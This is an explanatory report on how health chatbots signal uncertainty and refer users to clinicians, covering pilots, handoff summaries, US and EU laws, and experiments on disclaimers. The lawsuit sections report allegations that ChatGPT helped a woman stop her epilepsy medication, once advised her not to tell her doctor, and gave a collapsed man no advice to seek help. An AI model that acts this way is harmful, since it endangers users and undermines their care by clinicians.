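A phone number with a call button saves the user from working out whom to contact, provided the number is right. In one conversation that Bean and colleagues read, the model recommended that a participant living in the UK call a partial US phone number and Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number.

An LLM generates a phone number the same way it generates any other text, so it can give one for the wrong country. Ordinary software could instead look up the number from the device's location, much as Vatanparvar and colleagues recommend for the 988 crisis line. But the device may not be in the same country as the person who needs help, for example when someone in London asks about a parent in Sydney. Writing the country beside the number ("UK emergency services: 999") would let the user notice the mistake.

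A phone number also doesn't pass on the symptoms that the woman with asthma has typed into the chatbot, so she has to repeat them aloud while short of breath. If the chatbot displayed a two- or three-sentence summary for her to read out, she would have less to work out, and someone else in the house could read it for her.

### Booking an appointment

An assistant that books the appointment leaves the user with less to do. Amazon's assistant, Health AI, is linked to One Medical, the company's chain of primary care clinics. According to Amazon, the assistant recommends a level of care in the One Medical app and can book a virtual or in-person visit, often for the same or the next day. It also draws on the member's medical records, so it already has information about her asthma and current medicines.

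A booking link could do harm in an emergency. If a tool offers a 9:30 appointment to someone at two in the morning, the offer looks like a recommendation to wait, whatever the text above it says. A tool that suspects an emergency should therefore hide the booking link and show only the emergency number.

Booking systems also record a reason for the visit, which may be wrong. Two patients had to leave a study of a Google chatbot at a Boston clinic because they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their booking. One had a concern related to pregnancy and the other had a concern about mental health, both of which the study excluded.

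### A clinician in the same app

Other services let the user talk to a clinician without leaving the app. Amazon has extended Health AI from the One Medical app to its shopping site, where people who are not One Medical members can reach a provider by message or video, day or night. Eligible Amazon Prime members get up to five free message consultations for more than 30 common conditions, such as pink eye and acid reflux. After that, or without Prime, a visit costs $29. Doctronic, which offers an "AI doctor", charges $39 for a video visit after the chat and has doctors licensed in all 50 US states.

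A video call would let a clinician see how hard the woman with asthma is working to breathe and hear whether she can finish a sentence, signs that text analysis would miss if she didn't think to type them. But she would have to pay $29 first, and she may well decide not to if she has just read that her attack is probably mild.

Charging for consultations also gives the company a financial interest in the referral. Amazon sells the visits that its own assistant recommends, so it earns money from some false alarms that cost the user money. Free consultations remove that cost for the user, at least for the first five. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah. Patients whose renewal it refuses can get a code for a free video consultation, which gives them another way to get the medicine.

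Amazon says that Health AI directs customers to a human provider if it is uncertain about a clinical recommendation. This safeguard works only when the system detects its own uncertainty, which chatbots often fail to do. Amazon also describes separate "auditor agents" that review conversations as they happen, and routes to human providers for clinical review. These auditors, though also AI, could catch an error that the main system made confidently.

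### A clinician who checks the AI's work

Clinical review requires nothing extra from the user, because the AI's answer goes to a clinician whether or not she asks. The clinician can check it before the user sees it, while she is reading it, or afterwards.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these arrangements. At Alan Health, a physician must rate every reply from the company's chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. In simulated consultations with Google's medical chatbot, AMIE, the AI took the patient's history but gave its diagnosis and plan only to a supervising physician. Having a physician approve advice before the patient sees it is the safest order, but a 15-minute wait would be too long in a severe asthma attack.

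Their own study tested live supervision of AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with an urgent care appointment talked to AMIE up to five days before the visit. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. A physician watched each chat through a video call with screen sharing and had instructions to stop it if there was a risk that the patient would harm themselves or others, serious distress, potential clinical harm or a request to end the session.

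No physician had to stop a chat. In three cases, the physician stepped in with a remark, once to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to up to six chats. The remark about when to seek emergency care matters most here, because it concerned an instruction that a patient alone at home would have depended on.

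No chats were stopped among the 100 patients, but this does not rule out a true rate of up to about 3 in 100. If r is the true rate of chats that need stopping, the chance of seeing none in 100 is (1 − r)^100, which falls to 5% when r is about 3%. The patients were also at lower risk than the general public, because clinic staff had already judged that none of them needed emergency care, and the study excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies.

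Having physicians review every chat is also expensive. Every week, 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health. If each had one conversation and a physician spent one minute reviewing it, the reviews would take 5 million hours a week, the work of 125,000 physicians on 40-hour weeks. Review is therefore practical mainly for narrow services or selected conversations.

Utah is testing whether a company can reduce review in stages. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in which its AI writes first prescriptions for acne. Adults in Utah fill in a questionnaire and use a phone to scan their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes, they get a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages.

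| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect | – |

The AI can move to the next stage only if its decisions agree with the physicians' at least 95% of the time, no patient has a serious adverse event, and the state approves in writing. Patients can message a physician at any time at no extra cost.

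These conditions are strict for a small pilot, but patient numbers limit what they can show. Seeing no serious events in 100 patients is still consistent with a risk of up to 3%. With 500 patients, that upper bound falls to 0.6%. Agreement between physician and AI is also an imperfect target, because a physician who sees the AI's prescription first may be inclined to accept it.

The third stage depends heavily on patients reporting problems. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month, and five are wrong in ways the patients don't notice. A random 10% sample has only a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. That may be acceptable for acne, which the company calls "low risk". The same schedule would make no sense for urgent symptoms, because a weekly review would come days too late.

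The pilot is unusually clear about who is responsible. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which runs for 12 months, makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service. Nolla could still show a notice that "AI can make mistakes", but its terms of use may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output.

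The earlier Doctronic pilot also reduces review over time. Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Doctronic's AI only renews prescriptions, for 192 drugs, so another prescriber has already decided that the patient should take the drug. Nolla's AI makes that first decision.

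### What gets lost in the handoff

The information that led to a referral may not reach the clinician, even when the user does. The tool might have recorded that a user's inhaler has been wearing off faster each time, while the clinician sees only "asthma, breathless". This handoff loss wastes time, and it can undo the referral if a clinician without the timeline reaches the same reassuring conclusion that the tool had corrected.

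A good patient history is very useful for diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted.

In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested whether chatbots give patients a summary to hand to a clinician. They gave four cases to three models that approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each case began with a vague message, such as one about vomiting that the patient blamed on food poisoning, and revealed the danger over later turns. Without added instructions, none of the 12 conversations contained a structured summary for a clinician. When the researchers added a short instruction that included a request for one, 10 of the 12 did.

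Getting a summary therefore takes little effort, but the team recorded only whether one was present and did not rate its quality. Under their criteria, a summary should contain the timeline, the key facts for and against a serious cause, what is still unknown, how uncertain the assessment is and the reason for referral. For the woman with asthma, it might look like this.

| Part of the summary | Example |
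|---|---|
| Timeline | Three doses of reliever inhaler between midnight and 2 a.m., each helping for less time than the one before |
| Facts that raise concern | Known asthma; short of breath now |
| Facts that lower concern | Says she has no fever or chest pain |
| Missing facts | Oxygen level; whether she can say a full sentence in one breath |
| Uncertainty | Probably asthma, but a chest infection is possible |
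| Reason for referral | The inhaler is wearing off quickly, which can mean a severe attack |

The missing facts are probably the most useful part, because the clinician can ask about them first. The clinician would also want to know what the tool had already advised. If it told the user at midnight to rest, she may have lost two hours by following that advice.

The summary should keep the patient's own account apart from the tool's conclusions. The physicians who supervised AMIE warned about anchoring, the tendency to stick with the first diagnosis suggested. If the chatbot wrongly heads a summary "mild flare-up", the professional reading it could accept that label instead of catching the mistake.

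A summary can't include information that the tool never received. In a second version of the vomiting case, an LLM played the patient and answered only the questions that the model asked. The patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can be an emergency when combined with vomiting. The diabetes came up before the scripted disclosure in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. The instruction produced tidier notes and made the models ask questions before giving advice, but it did not make them ask the question that would have revealed the diabetes.

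A good summary can also arrive too late or not at all. Staff in the Boston study sent clinicians AMIE's full transcript and a summary before each appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read either one. AMIE was separate from the clinic's record system, so staff had to store each transcript securely and email it, which took time. When clinicians read the material, they found it helpful for 33 of 44 visits, and for 25 of those 44 they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

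Connecting the chatbot to the record system would prevent that delay, but it raises a privacy question. Amazon does not automatically add Health AI conversations to a One Medical patient's record. Someone who asked about a sexual problem or a frightening thought may prefer this. But unless the conversation reaches the clinician another way, a patient with a long story has to repeat it. If the tool showed patients a summary at referral and asked whether to send it to the clinician, they could decide for themselves and correct any errors.

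### How many people complete a referral

In the Boston study, 98 of the 100 patients who finished the chat went to their appointment, which Brodeur and colleagues present as a high rate of follow-up. This is weak evidence about referrals by an AI, because all 100 had booked before they spoke to AMIE and had volunteered for a study that paid them. The study also had no comparison group to show how many would have attended without the chat.

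Of the two patients who missed their appointments, one no longer had symptoms. The other was outside Massachusetts when her video appointment was due, and state law did not allow it to go ahead. Both later saw their own clinician and came to no harm. Counting both simply as failures would be misleading, because the first may no longer have needed the visit, and the second was willing to attend but could not use the referral route from outside the state.

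Surveys such as KFF's don't provide the rate either, because they count everyone who followed up with a doctor, whether or not the AI had advised it. A proper measure has to start with the people whom the tool advised to seek care:

follow-through rate = users who received the advised care in the advised time ÷ users whom the tool advised to seek it

The follow-through rate should count only people who get help within the time the tool advised. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot tells 100 people to get help the same night. Sixty click the link or button and 45 eventually see a professional, but only 30 do so that night. The follow-through rate is 30%, though a company that counted clicks would report 60%.

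Amazon is in a good position to measure whether users follow referrals, since it runs both the assistant and the clinics. The company behind a general chatbot usually can't see what users do after they close the window, but it could ask. A message the next morning ("Did you get help last night?") would give it an estimate, and might still reach someone who had gone back to bed instead of getting help. A company that also had the clinic's findings would learn which referrals had been necessary, and could use those cases to set its threshold for referral.

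## What the law requires of warnings and human contact

Companies mostly decide whether to warn users or offer them a way to reach a professional, but a few laws require some of this. The most direct is California's AB 3030, in force since 1 January 2025, which requires certain health providers to tell patients that AI wrote a message and how to reach a human.

### Clinics' messages under AB 3030

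The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies to health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical information, meaning information about the patient's health. Messages about appointments, bills and other clerical matters are exempt. The placement of the required notice depends on the medium. Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024) sets out the main cases for the law firm's clients.

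| Medium | Where the AI notice must appear |
|---|---|
| Letters, emails and other single messages | Prominently, at the start of each one |
| Chat and other continuous online exchanges | Prominently, throughout the exchange |
| Audio | Spoken at the start and the end |
| Video | Prominently, throughout |

The notice only has to tell the patient that generative AI produced the message. It doesn't have to warn that the message could be wrong, so it can be even less informative than "AI can make mistakes".

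The second requirement is more useful. BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare* explains that each message must also include clear instructions for contacting a human provider or another appropriate person. But the law sets no opening hours or response time. If the woman with asthma had asked her own clinic's chatbot her question at two in the morning, the clinic could have complied by telling her to phone at eight.

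A provider can omit both the notice and the instructions if a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed the message. This exemption is sensible if the review is careful, since the professional then takes over the job of catching errors. But the law doesn't define a careful review, and a patient who receives a hastily approved message has no way of knowing that AI drafted it.

General chatbots appear to fall outside AB 3030 because OpenAI and Google are not clinics or physicians' offices. An earlier draft, the California Legislature's *CA AB3030*, was worded more broadly, applying to "An entity, including" the same kinds of provider. But it covered only tools that generate responses for providers to use with patients, so it probably would have excluded ChatGPT too.

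The law probably applies when a One Medical clinic in California uses Amazon's Health AI to answer a member's question about her asthma. It is less clear that the law applies when the assistant answers the same question on Amazon's shopping site.

LexBlog notes that the law also covers only systems that create new content, not those that make a prediction or recommendation from existing data. An older symptom checker that picks from prewritten advice would therefore need no notice, even if its advice were worse than a chatbot's. The state's medical boards enforce the law for physicians, and licensing rules govern enforcement for facilities and clinics.

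The Medical Board of California's (2024) analysis of the bill quotes a description of it as "an important step towards instilling public trust". That aim differs from calibrated trust, because a notice could make patients trust a clinic more for being open about its use of AI without helping them judge any particular message.

### Posing as a licensed professional

Another California law, AB 489, does apply to chatbot companies. Since January 2026, anyone who develops or deploys an AI system may not use terms, letters or phrases that imply a health care licence in its advertising or replies. The system also may not suggest that a licensed human is giving the advice. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, and the professional licensing boards enforce the law.

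AB 489 does not require a notice, so it has no rules on how to display one. It removes a false reason to trust a chatbot, such as "Dr" before its name, but does not help users judge its answers. A chatbot that says "this is a mild flare-up" in the manner of an experienced physician seems to comply as long as it claims no title.

Doctronic's phrase "AI doctor" is hard to classify. It makes clear that no human is answering, but it uses a title that California reserves for licensed people. A board or a court would have to decide whether adding "AI" is enough to comply with the law.

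### Crisis lines in companion chatbots

California and New York were among the first states to require chatbots themselves to make referrals. Both laws cover companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship with the user. California's definition excludes bots that only handle customer service, as well as most voice assistants. It is debatable how far the definition covers a general chatbot that some people treat as a friend.

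California's SB 243 bars an operator from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for suicide and self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the protocol must include a message referring them to a crisis service such as a hotline or text line. The operator must publish the protocol on its website. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must show a clear notice that it is AI.

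New York's law, in force since November 2025, likewise requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. It is more exact about when to tell users that they are not talking to a human, requiring a notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues.

These rules require escalation for only one kind of emergency. Neither law would require a companion chatbot that recognised a severe asthma attack to mention an ambulance.

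From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. The law calls for evidence-based methods of measuring suicidal thoughts, which sets a real standard for detection. But a count of referrals can't show whether anyone called, or how many people in danger never got a referral. When ChatGPT Health's crisis banner failed, it was usually because it didn't appear for someone in danger.

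### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The European Union's AI Act has a broader notice rule. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required companies that provide AI systems for direct use by the public to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. The information must be clear, distinguishable and accessible to people with disabilities, and it must reach the user no later than the first interaction. No notice is necessary if the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Someone who opens ChatGPT to ask about her breathing presumably knows already, so the rule may not require a notice in her case.

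The amendment that took effect in July 2026 left this duty in place but postponed the Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems. Those rules will apply from December 2027 to systems for triaging emergency patients, which the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety certification, including many medical devices.

Those postponed rules are the most relevant to calibrated trust. Providers of high-risk systems will have to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use and design the systems so that the people overseeing them stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output. Both duties mainly serve the organisation that uses the system and the staff who supervise it. A patient typing symptoms into a hospital's triage software might not learn how accurate it is, even though the hospital would.

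### Wellness software and medical devices

In the United States, the main legal question is whether a product counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. That depends largely on what the maker intends the product to do. Software meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is generally a device, while software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle is not if it has no connection with diagnosing or treating disease. Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, but only if it serves professionals who can check the basis of its recommendations themselves, so tools that advise patients directly do not qualify.

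A company has a legal reason to write that its chatbot "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", whether or not users read it, because the statement is evidence of the company's intent. The FDA can also consider the product's design and marketing.

The boundary also affects how a tool may refer people. Under FDA guidance revised in January 2026, a wellness product may suggest that a professional's assessment could be helpful when a reading falls outside the usual range, so long as the message doesn't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. A watch app on the wellness side of the line could therefore tell the woman with asthma to consider speaking to a professional, but it couldn't tell her that her readings suggested a severe attack and that she needed an ambulance. The rule discourages unproven diagnoses but also makes referrals vaguer.

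At least one FDA device rule requires evidence from user testing. It covers non-prescription apps that analyse a heart tracing, or electrocardiogram (ECG). The maker must show that users can interpret the app's output correctly and understand when to seek medical care. The labelling must also describe situations where the software may perform less well than expected. An ECG app on a watch must meet this standard before it goes on sale, but a chatbot that answers questions about chest pain can avoid it by staying outside the device rules.

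### The signals that the law leaves open

None of these rules requires a tool to show the public how confident it is in an answer.

| Rule | Confidence display | Required wording | Route to a human | Evidence that users understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 3030 | No | AI produced the message | Instructions for reaching a person | No |
| AB 489 | No | None | No | No |
| California and New York companion laws | No | The user is talking to AI | Crisis service, for suicide and self-harm only | No |
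| EU AI Act, Article 50 | No | The user is dealing with AI | No | No |
| FDA rule on ECG apps | No | When the app may perform poorly | No, but users must know when to seek care | Yes |

It is probably wise for the law not to require confidence figures for now. If it required a percentage beside every answer without a test of calibration, users would see many inflated figures.

The choice of qualifier is harder to defend, because all the wording these laws require is fixed, and fixed notices have the weakest evidence of any effect among qualifiers. Legislators may prefer them because an inspector can easily check whether a notice is on the screen, while checking whether a hedge suits the answer would require a medical opinion on each answer.

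Utah may extend the same approach. According to Tanatarova, a draft bill there would require providers to tell patients when they use certain AI systems. It would also settle who is liable when an AI error harms a patient, as the state's agreement with Nolla already does for one acne service. Unlike a duty to display warnings, liability gives a company a reason to find out whether they work.

### Winters v. OpenAI

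Where no statute prescribes a warning, a court may have to decide whether a company's own warning was adequate. Scott Winters, the Florida pastor who nearly died of a blood clot in the lungs, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. No court has yet tested his claims, which include defective design and failure to warn.

The Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) describes a chatbot's warnings fading over time. In October 2024, Winters asked GPT-4o about numbness in his thigh, and the reply told him when to seek medical attention and advised him to consult a provider. In February 2025, the reply to a question about a prostate blood test offered an interpretation and help with a treatment plan, but no such advice. Winters alleges that his conversations contained fewer disclaimers as they grew longer. If that is right, most disclaimer counts would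 miss the decline because they are based on tests that ask a single question.

In June 2025, after collapsing with dizziness, he sent the chatbot a photograph from the floor. He alleges that it explained how to scoot back to his recliner and did not tell him to get help. It later suggested he would need eight to ten more episodes before his condition counted as serious. His doctors thought immobility had probably caused the clots.

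A permanent line under the chat warned users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Winters calls this warning "small" and "meager". He also alleges that OpenAI could have interrupted his medical conversations but never did. Its software, for example, scores messages for several kinds of risk and blocks requests for copyrighted lyrics.

EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* summarises OpenAI's reply. OpenAI says its terms of service rule out using ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment, but that disclaimer is even further from the chatbot's answer than the line under the chat. The company also says newer models are better at recognising when someone needs professional care. Later triage tests give this some support, but it does not answer a claim about GPT-4o. Winters also alleges that OpenAI's usage policies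 did not bar people from seeking personalised medical advice without a professional until October 2025, three months after his embolism.

His case has difficulties too. By his own account, emergency staff examined him after the first severe episode and told him he appeared stable, and the chatbot did mention a neurologist. To win on failure to warn, he must persuade the court that a better warning would have changed what he did. He argues that it would have introduced "necessary skepticism", but research on standard disclaimers provides little support for this. His argument would be stronger if he pointed to longer warnings about specific harms.

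He also cites California's ban on implying a medical licence as evidence of public policy. That law took effect about six months after his embolism. The chatbot replies he quotes contain authoritative advice but no claim to be a doctor.

### Wan v. OpenAI

The parents of Bowen Wan, the Seattle woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI in California in October 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they accuse ChatGPT of in effect practising medicine without a licence. They say it designed a schedule for coming off lamotrigine, the drug that controlled her seizures. Her daily dose went from 400 milligrams to zero. No court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

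Referral is central to this case. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) cites New York Times reporting on the chat logs, in which Wan raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but mostly did not. The family alleges that ChatGPT described her seizures and other symptoms as part of recovery and once advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan.

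Wan already had a doctor, so instructions for finding one would not have helped her. If the allegations are accurate, she needed a tool that refused every time she asked it to plan the taper without her doctor. When only some replies refer the user to a doctor, the user has to decide which replies to believe.

### Iowa's consumer fraud case

Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, is also suing OpenAI, using the state's consumer fraud law. Bird accuses the company of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, particularly for minors, according to Opsahl's *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026). The harms listed in her petition include false medical advice and encouragement of violence and self-harm. Seven other states have filed or announced suits. Florida had already sued in June, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical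 advice, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

Consumer fraud claims concern what a company led its customers to believe. A small notice that its tool can make mistakes could offer the company little protection if its advertising gave the opposite impression.

Winters asks the court to order the most specific changes to the product: comprehensive warnings, fixed refusals to answer questions about diagnosis and treatment, and an automatic end to any conversation in which the user needs immediate medical help. The refusals would prevent some dangerous advice, but they would also block correct answers, including one that told the woman with asthma to call an ambulance. Ending her conversation would help only if the final message gave her the emergency number.

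## How the signals work in combination

If a court gave Winters everything he asks for, ChatGPT would show warnings, refusals and emergency messages in the same conversation. It is hard to predict how people would respond, because most experiments change one signal at a time. Users often see several at once. One screen can hold a confidence label, a hedge in the reply, a button for a nurse line and a permanent disclaimer at the bottom.

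### What each signal adds

Suppose the chatbot wrongly advises the woman with asthma to rest until eight, and attaches all three signals to that advice. She can judge how much checking the advice needs from the display "Confidence: 55%". She learns what to check from the hedge "I can't tell how severe this is without knowing whether you can say a full sentence in one breath". She can then use the nurse line button to reach someone who can check it for her.

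Each signal is less useful alone. If the user saw only the confidence figure, she would know that the advice was uncertain, but not which part of it or what to do next. If she saw only the qualifier, she could test her breathing, but she would have nobody to ask if the result was unclear, for instance if she could only just finish the sentence. If she saw only the referral button, she might see no reason to press it, since the reply has just described her attack as mild.

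Confidence displays, qualifiers and referrals to human experts protect a user less when they all depend on the same estimate. Suppose each signal appears on half of a chatbot's dangerous mistakes. If the signals appear independently, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of those mistakes carry no signal. If the software derives all three from one confidence estimate, they appear on the same half, and 50% of the mistakes carry no signal, the same as with one signal alone.

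It is a realistic worry that all three signals could fail together, since ChatGPT Health's confidence estimates were almost as high for wrong advice as for right advice. A tool that based all three signals on such an estimate would have shown high confidence, no qualifier and no referral for many of the missed asthma attacks, and a user could easily take these as three separate reassurances. A designer can prevent this by triggering at least one signal independently, with a fixed notice or a separate risk classifier.

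### "92% likely to be mild" beside "go to hospital"

Two signals can seem to contradict each other even when both are right. Suppose a better chatbot estimates that the woman's attack is 92% likely to be a mild flare-up, but a red panel above the reply displays an instruction to go to the emergency department. She could reasonably conclude that one signal is wrong, and if she believes the one she prefers, she will go back to bed.

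The figure describes what the patient probably has, while the panel also reflects the harm of being wrong. If missing an emergency is 20 times as harmful as a needless visit, an 8% risk of an emergency justifies the trip.

A tool can reconcile 92% confidence that a flare-up is mild with advice to go to the emergency department by explaining the danger of being wrong: "Go to the emergency department now. This is probably a mild flare-up, but about 8 in 100 attacks like this are dangerous, and waiting at home with one of those could kill you." This message replaces the 92%, which sounds like a reason to stay at home, with the 8% risk that justifies going.

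A company without data on similar attacks could leave out the number and write "This is probably mild, but if it isn't, waiting could kill you." Researchers do not seem to have tested either wording, and both could badly frighten someone whose attack is mild.

Other combinations can cause similar confusion.

| Signals on the same screen | How a user might misread them | A possible fix |
|---|---|---|
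| "AI can make mistakes" under "Call an ambulance now" | The instruction may be one of the mistakes | Add "If in doubt, call" to the instruction |
| "Confidence: 95%" beside "I can't tell how severe this is" | The chatbot is 95% sure that the attack is mild | "95% sure this is asthma, but not sure how severe it is" |
| "See a doctor if you're worried" under a red emergency panel | Going to hospital is optional | Show only the panel |

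The order of the signals probably matters too. For the master's thesis *Designing Adaptive Explainable Interfaces for Agentic Health Assistants*, Kaars Sijpesteijn (2026) tested three interfaces with 11 people. Participants sometimes described the most complex designs as the most trustworthy in theory, but they preferred to see the next steps first, then a short reason, with detailed evidence available on request. The test used a non-urgent scenario and measured participants' reported trust and willingness to use the assistant, so it only weakly supports putting next steps first in an emergency.

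### Three interventions on the same tasks

Comparing signals across studies is difficult because the tasks and participants differ. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, avoided this problem by testing three interventions on the same tasks, though none of the tasks concerned health. Each of 400 US crowd workers answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again, with a small bonus for being right. The researchers randomly assigned good or bad advice.

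One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a disclaimer that the model might lack context, so they should verify the information and adapt it to their problem. A third saw the advice with uncertain words in pink or red. The last group got an argument for an answer but had to work out the answer themselves.

The table shows the acceptance gaps calculated from the published reliance rates. Bo and colleagues counted only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, people count in the table as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it.

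| Version | Right advice followed, logic | Wrong advice followed, logic | Acceptance gap, logic | Acceptance gap, jars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points | 19 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points | 21 points |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 points | 22 points |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 21 points | 0 points |

The disclaimer, the simplest intervention, did best on the logic questions. It was also the only one to significantly improve the researchers' main measure, the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice (p = 0.04). But the researchers tested this ratio twelve times, once per intervention for the logic questions and at three cut-offs for the jars. One result at that level in twelve tests would not be surprising even if none of the interventions worked.

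If the improvement is real, this disclaimer may have worked where Henestrosa and Kimmerle's basic one did not because it told people what to do and why. Participants also saw only four pieces of advice, too few for them to stop noticing the disclaimer, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the effect might not last.

In Bo and colleagues' study, highlighting led people to follow wrong advice less often on the logic questions, but apparently correct advice less often too. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, red words raised agreement with the AI. The results may differ because all of Bo's participants had already worked out their own answer and could return to it.

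Withholding the answer gave the most uneven results. It widened the gap on the logic questions but removed it on the jar task, where the time participants spent on the advice, relative to their first attempt, was nearly twice that of the group given plain advice. A health tool could withhold the answer to help someone understand a cholesterol result, but it should tell a breathless person directly to call an ambulance.

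People's confidence also poorly reflected how well they had decided. On the logic questions, it rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice. The disclaimer was the only intervention under which following wrong advice raised confidence less than following right advice.

Bo and colleagues never combined the interventions, so their results cannot show whether a disclaimer would add anything to highlighting. They also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so a prompt to verify might do more good in a health tool that offers a reliable page or a nurse to check with.

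### Uncertainty backed by a responsible professional

People may accept uncertainty more easily if they know someone will help them resolve it. The closest evidence is a randomised trial of 120 adults awaiting planned surgery at a hospital in Ağrı, Türkiye (Gökmen and Demir Gökmen, 2026, *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*).

Half of the patients had a five- to seven-minute conversation with a nurse about AI. The nurse explained that AI may support health professionals but does not replace them, that information about or from AI can be general or uncertain, and that the care team remains responsible for decisions. The other half had a conversation of similar length with a nurse about routine preparation for surgery. The trial tested communication about AI rather than an app, and the patients' care involved no AI system.

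| Outcome (possible range) | Conversation about AI | Routine conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before surgery (4–20) | 9.28 | 12.48 |
| Perceived control (8–40) | 25.83 | 22.62 |
| Uncertainty about AI (4–20) | 7.33 | 11.70 |
| Clarity of information (4–20) | 17.20 | 12.80 |
| Trust in the clinical team (4–20) | 16.20 | 12.43 |

The groups' uncertainty about AI differed by 2.51 standard deviations (d = −2.51), a very large effect for a short conversation. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen attribute most of it to the study's design, because their questions closely followed the nurse's script, which the comparison group had never heard. The same applies to the results for clarity and trust.

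The anxiety result is more informative because it comes from an established questionnaire about surgery. After adjusting for initial anxiety, the difference was 2.56 points, above the 2 points the researchers had set as a meaningful change. But patients knew which conversation they'd had, and they rated their anxiety the same day. If someone in the comparison group asked about AI, the nurse postponed the answer until after the final questionnaire, which may have left that person uneasy. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen think the direction of the effect is probably real and its size inflated, which seems fair.

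The trial also cannot show that telling people professionals remain responsible made the uncertainty of AI information easier to bear, because every group that heard about the uncertainty also heard about the responsibility. Members of the public who advised the researchers thought the pairing mattered, because unexplained uncertainty can provoke anxiety. Their hypothesis is sensible, but testing it would require another group that hears only about the uncertainty.

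Patients can feel less uncertain without having calibrated trust. The questionnaire did not measure whether their beliefs about AI were accurate, and Gökmen and Demir Gökmen acknowledge that some may have become wrongly certain.

A company could not simply copy the nurse's script into a chatbot. In the hospital, a team really was responsible for each patient. But no professional knows about the asthma attack at two in the morning, so a line such as "your care team remains responsible" would falsely reassure the user. The company could honestly use it only after a clinician had taken on the case.

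### The voice that gives the advice

Trust signals appear alongside everything else in a reply, including its tone. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) tested how much the apparent speaker matters. The participants were 61 community health workers, called ASHAs, in rural Rajasthan, India, rather than ordinary consumers. ASHAs are local women who support maternal and newborn care, usually with limited training and little supervision.

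The researchers made four versions of a WhatsApp chatbot that gave the same health advice in different ways. One was neutral, one cited what most nearby ASHAs do, one told a story about a fellow ASHA, and one quoted health department guidelines. Each worker compared the versions in pairs, then looked at four screenshots of advice and decided whether she would follow it. About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Some questions were routine, such as when to give a vaccine, and others involved conflicts with families, such as resistance to a hospital birth.

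Wadhwa and colleagues use "calibrated trust" for what is here called the acceptance gap.

| Voice | Times preferred (of 61) | Acceptance gap, routine questions | Acceptance gap, contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22 | 26.3 points | 32.4 points |
| What most nearby ASHAs do | 36 | 29.5 points | −8.6 points |
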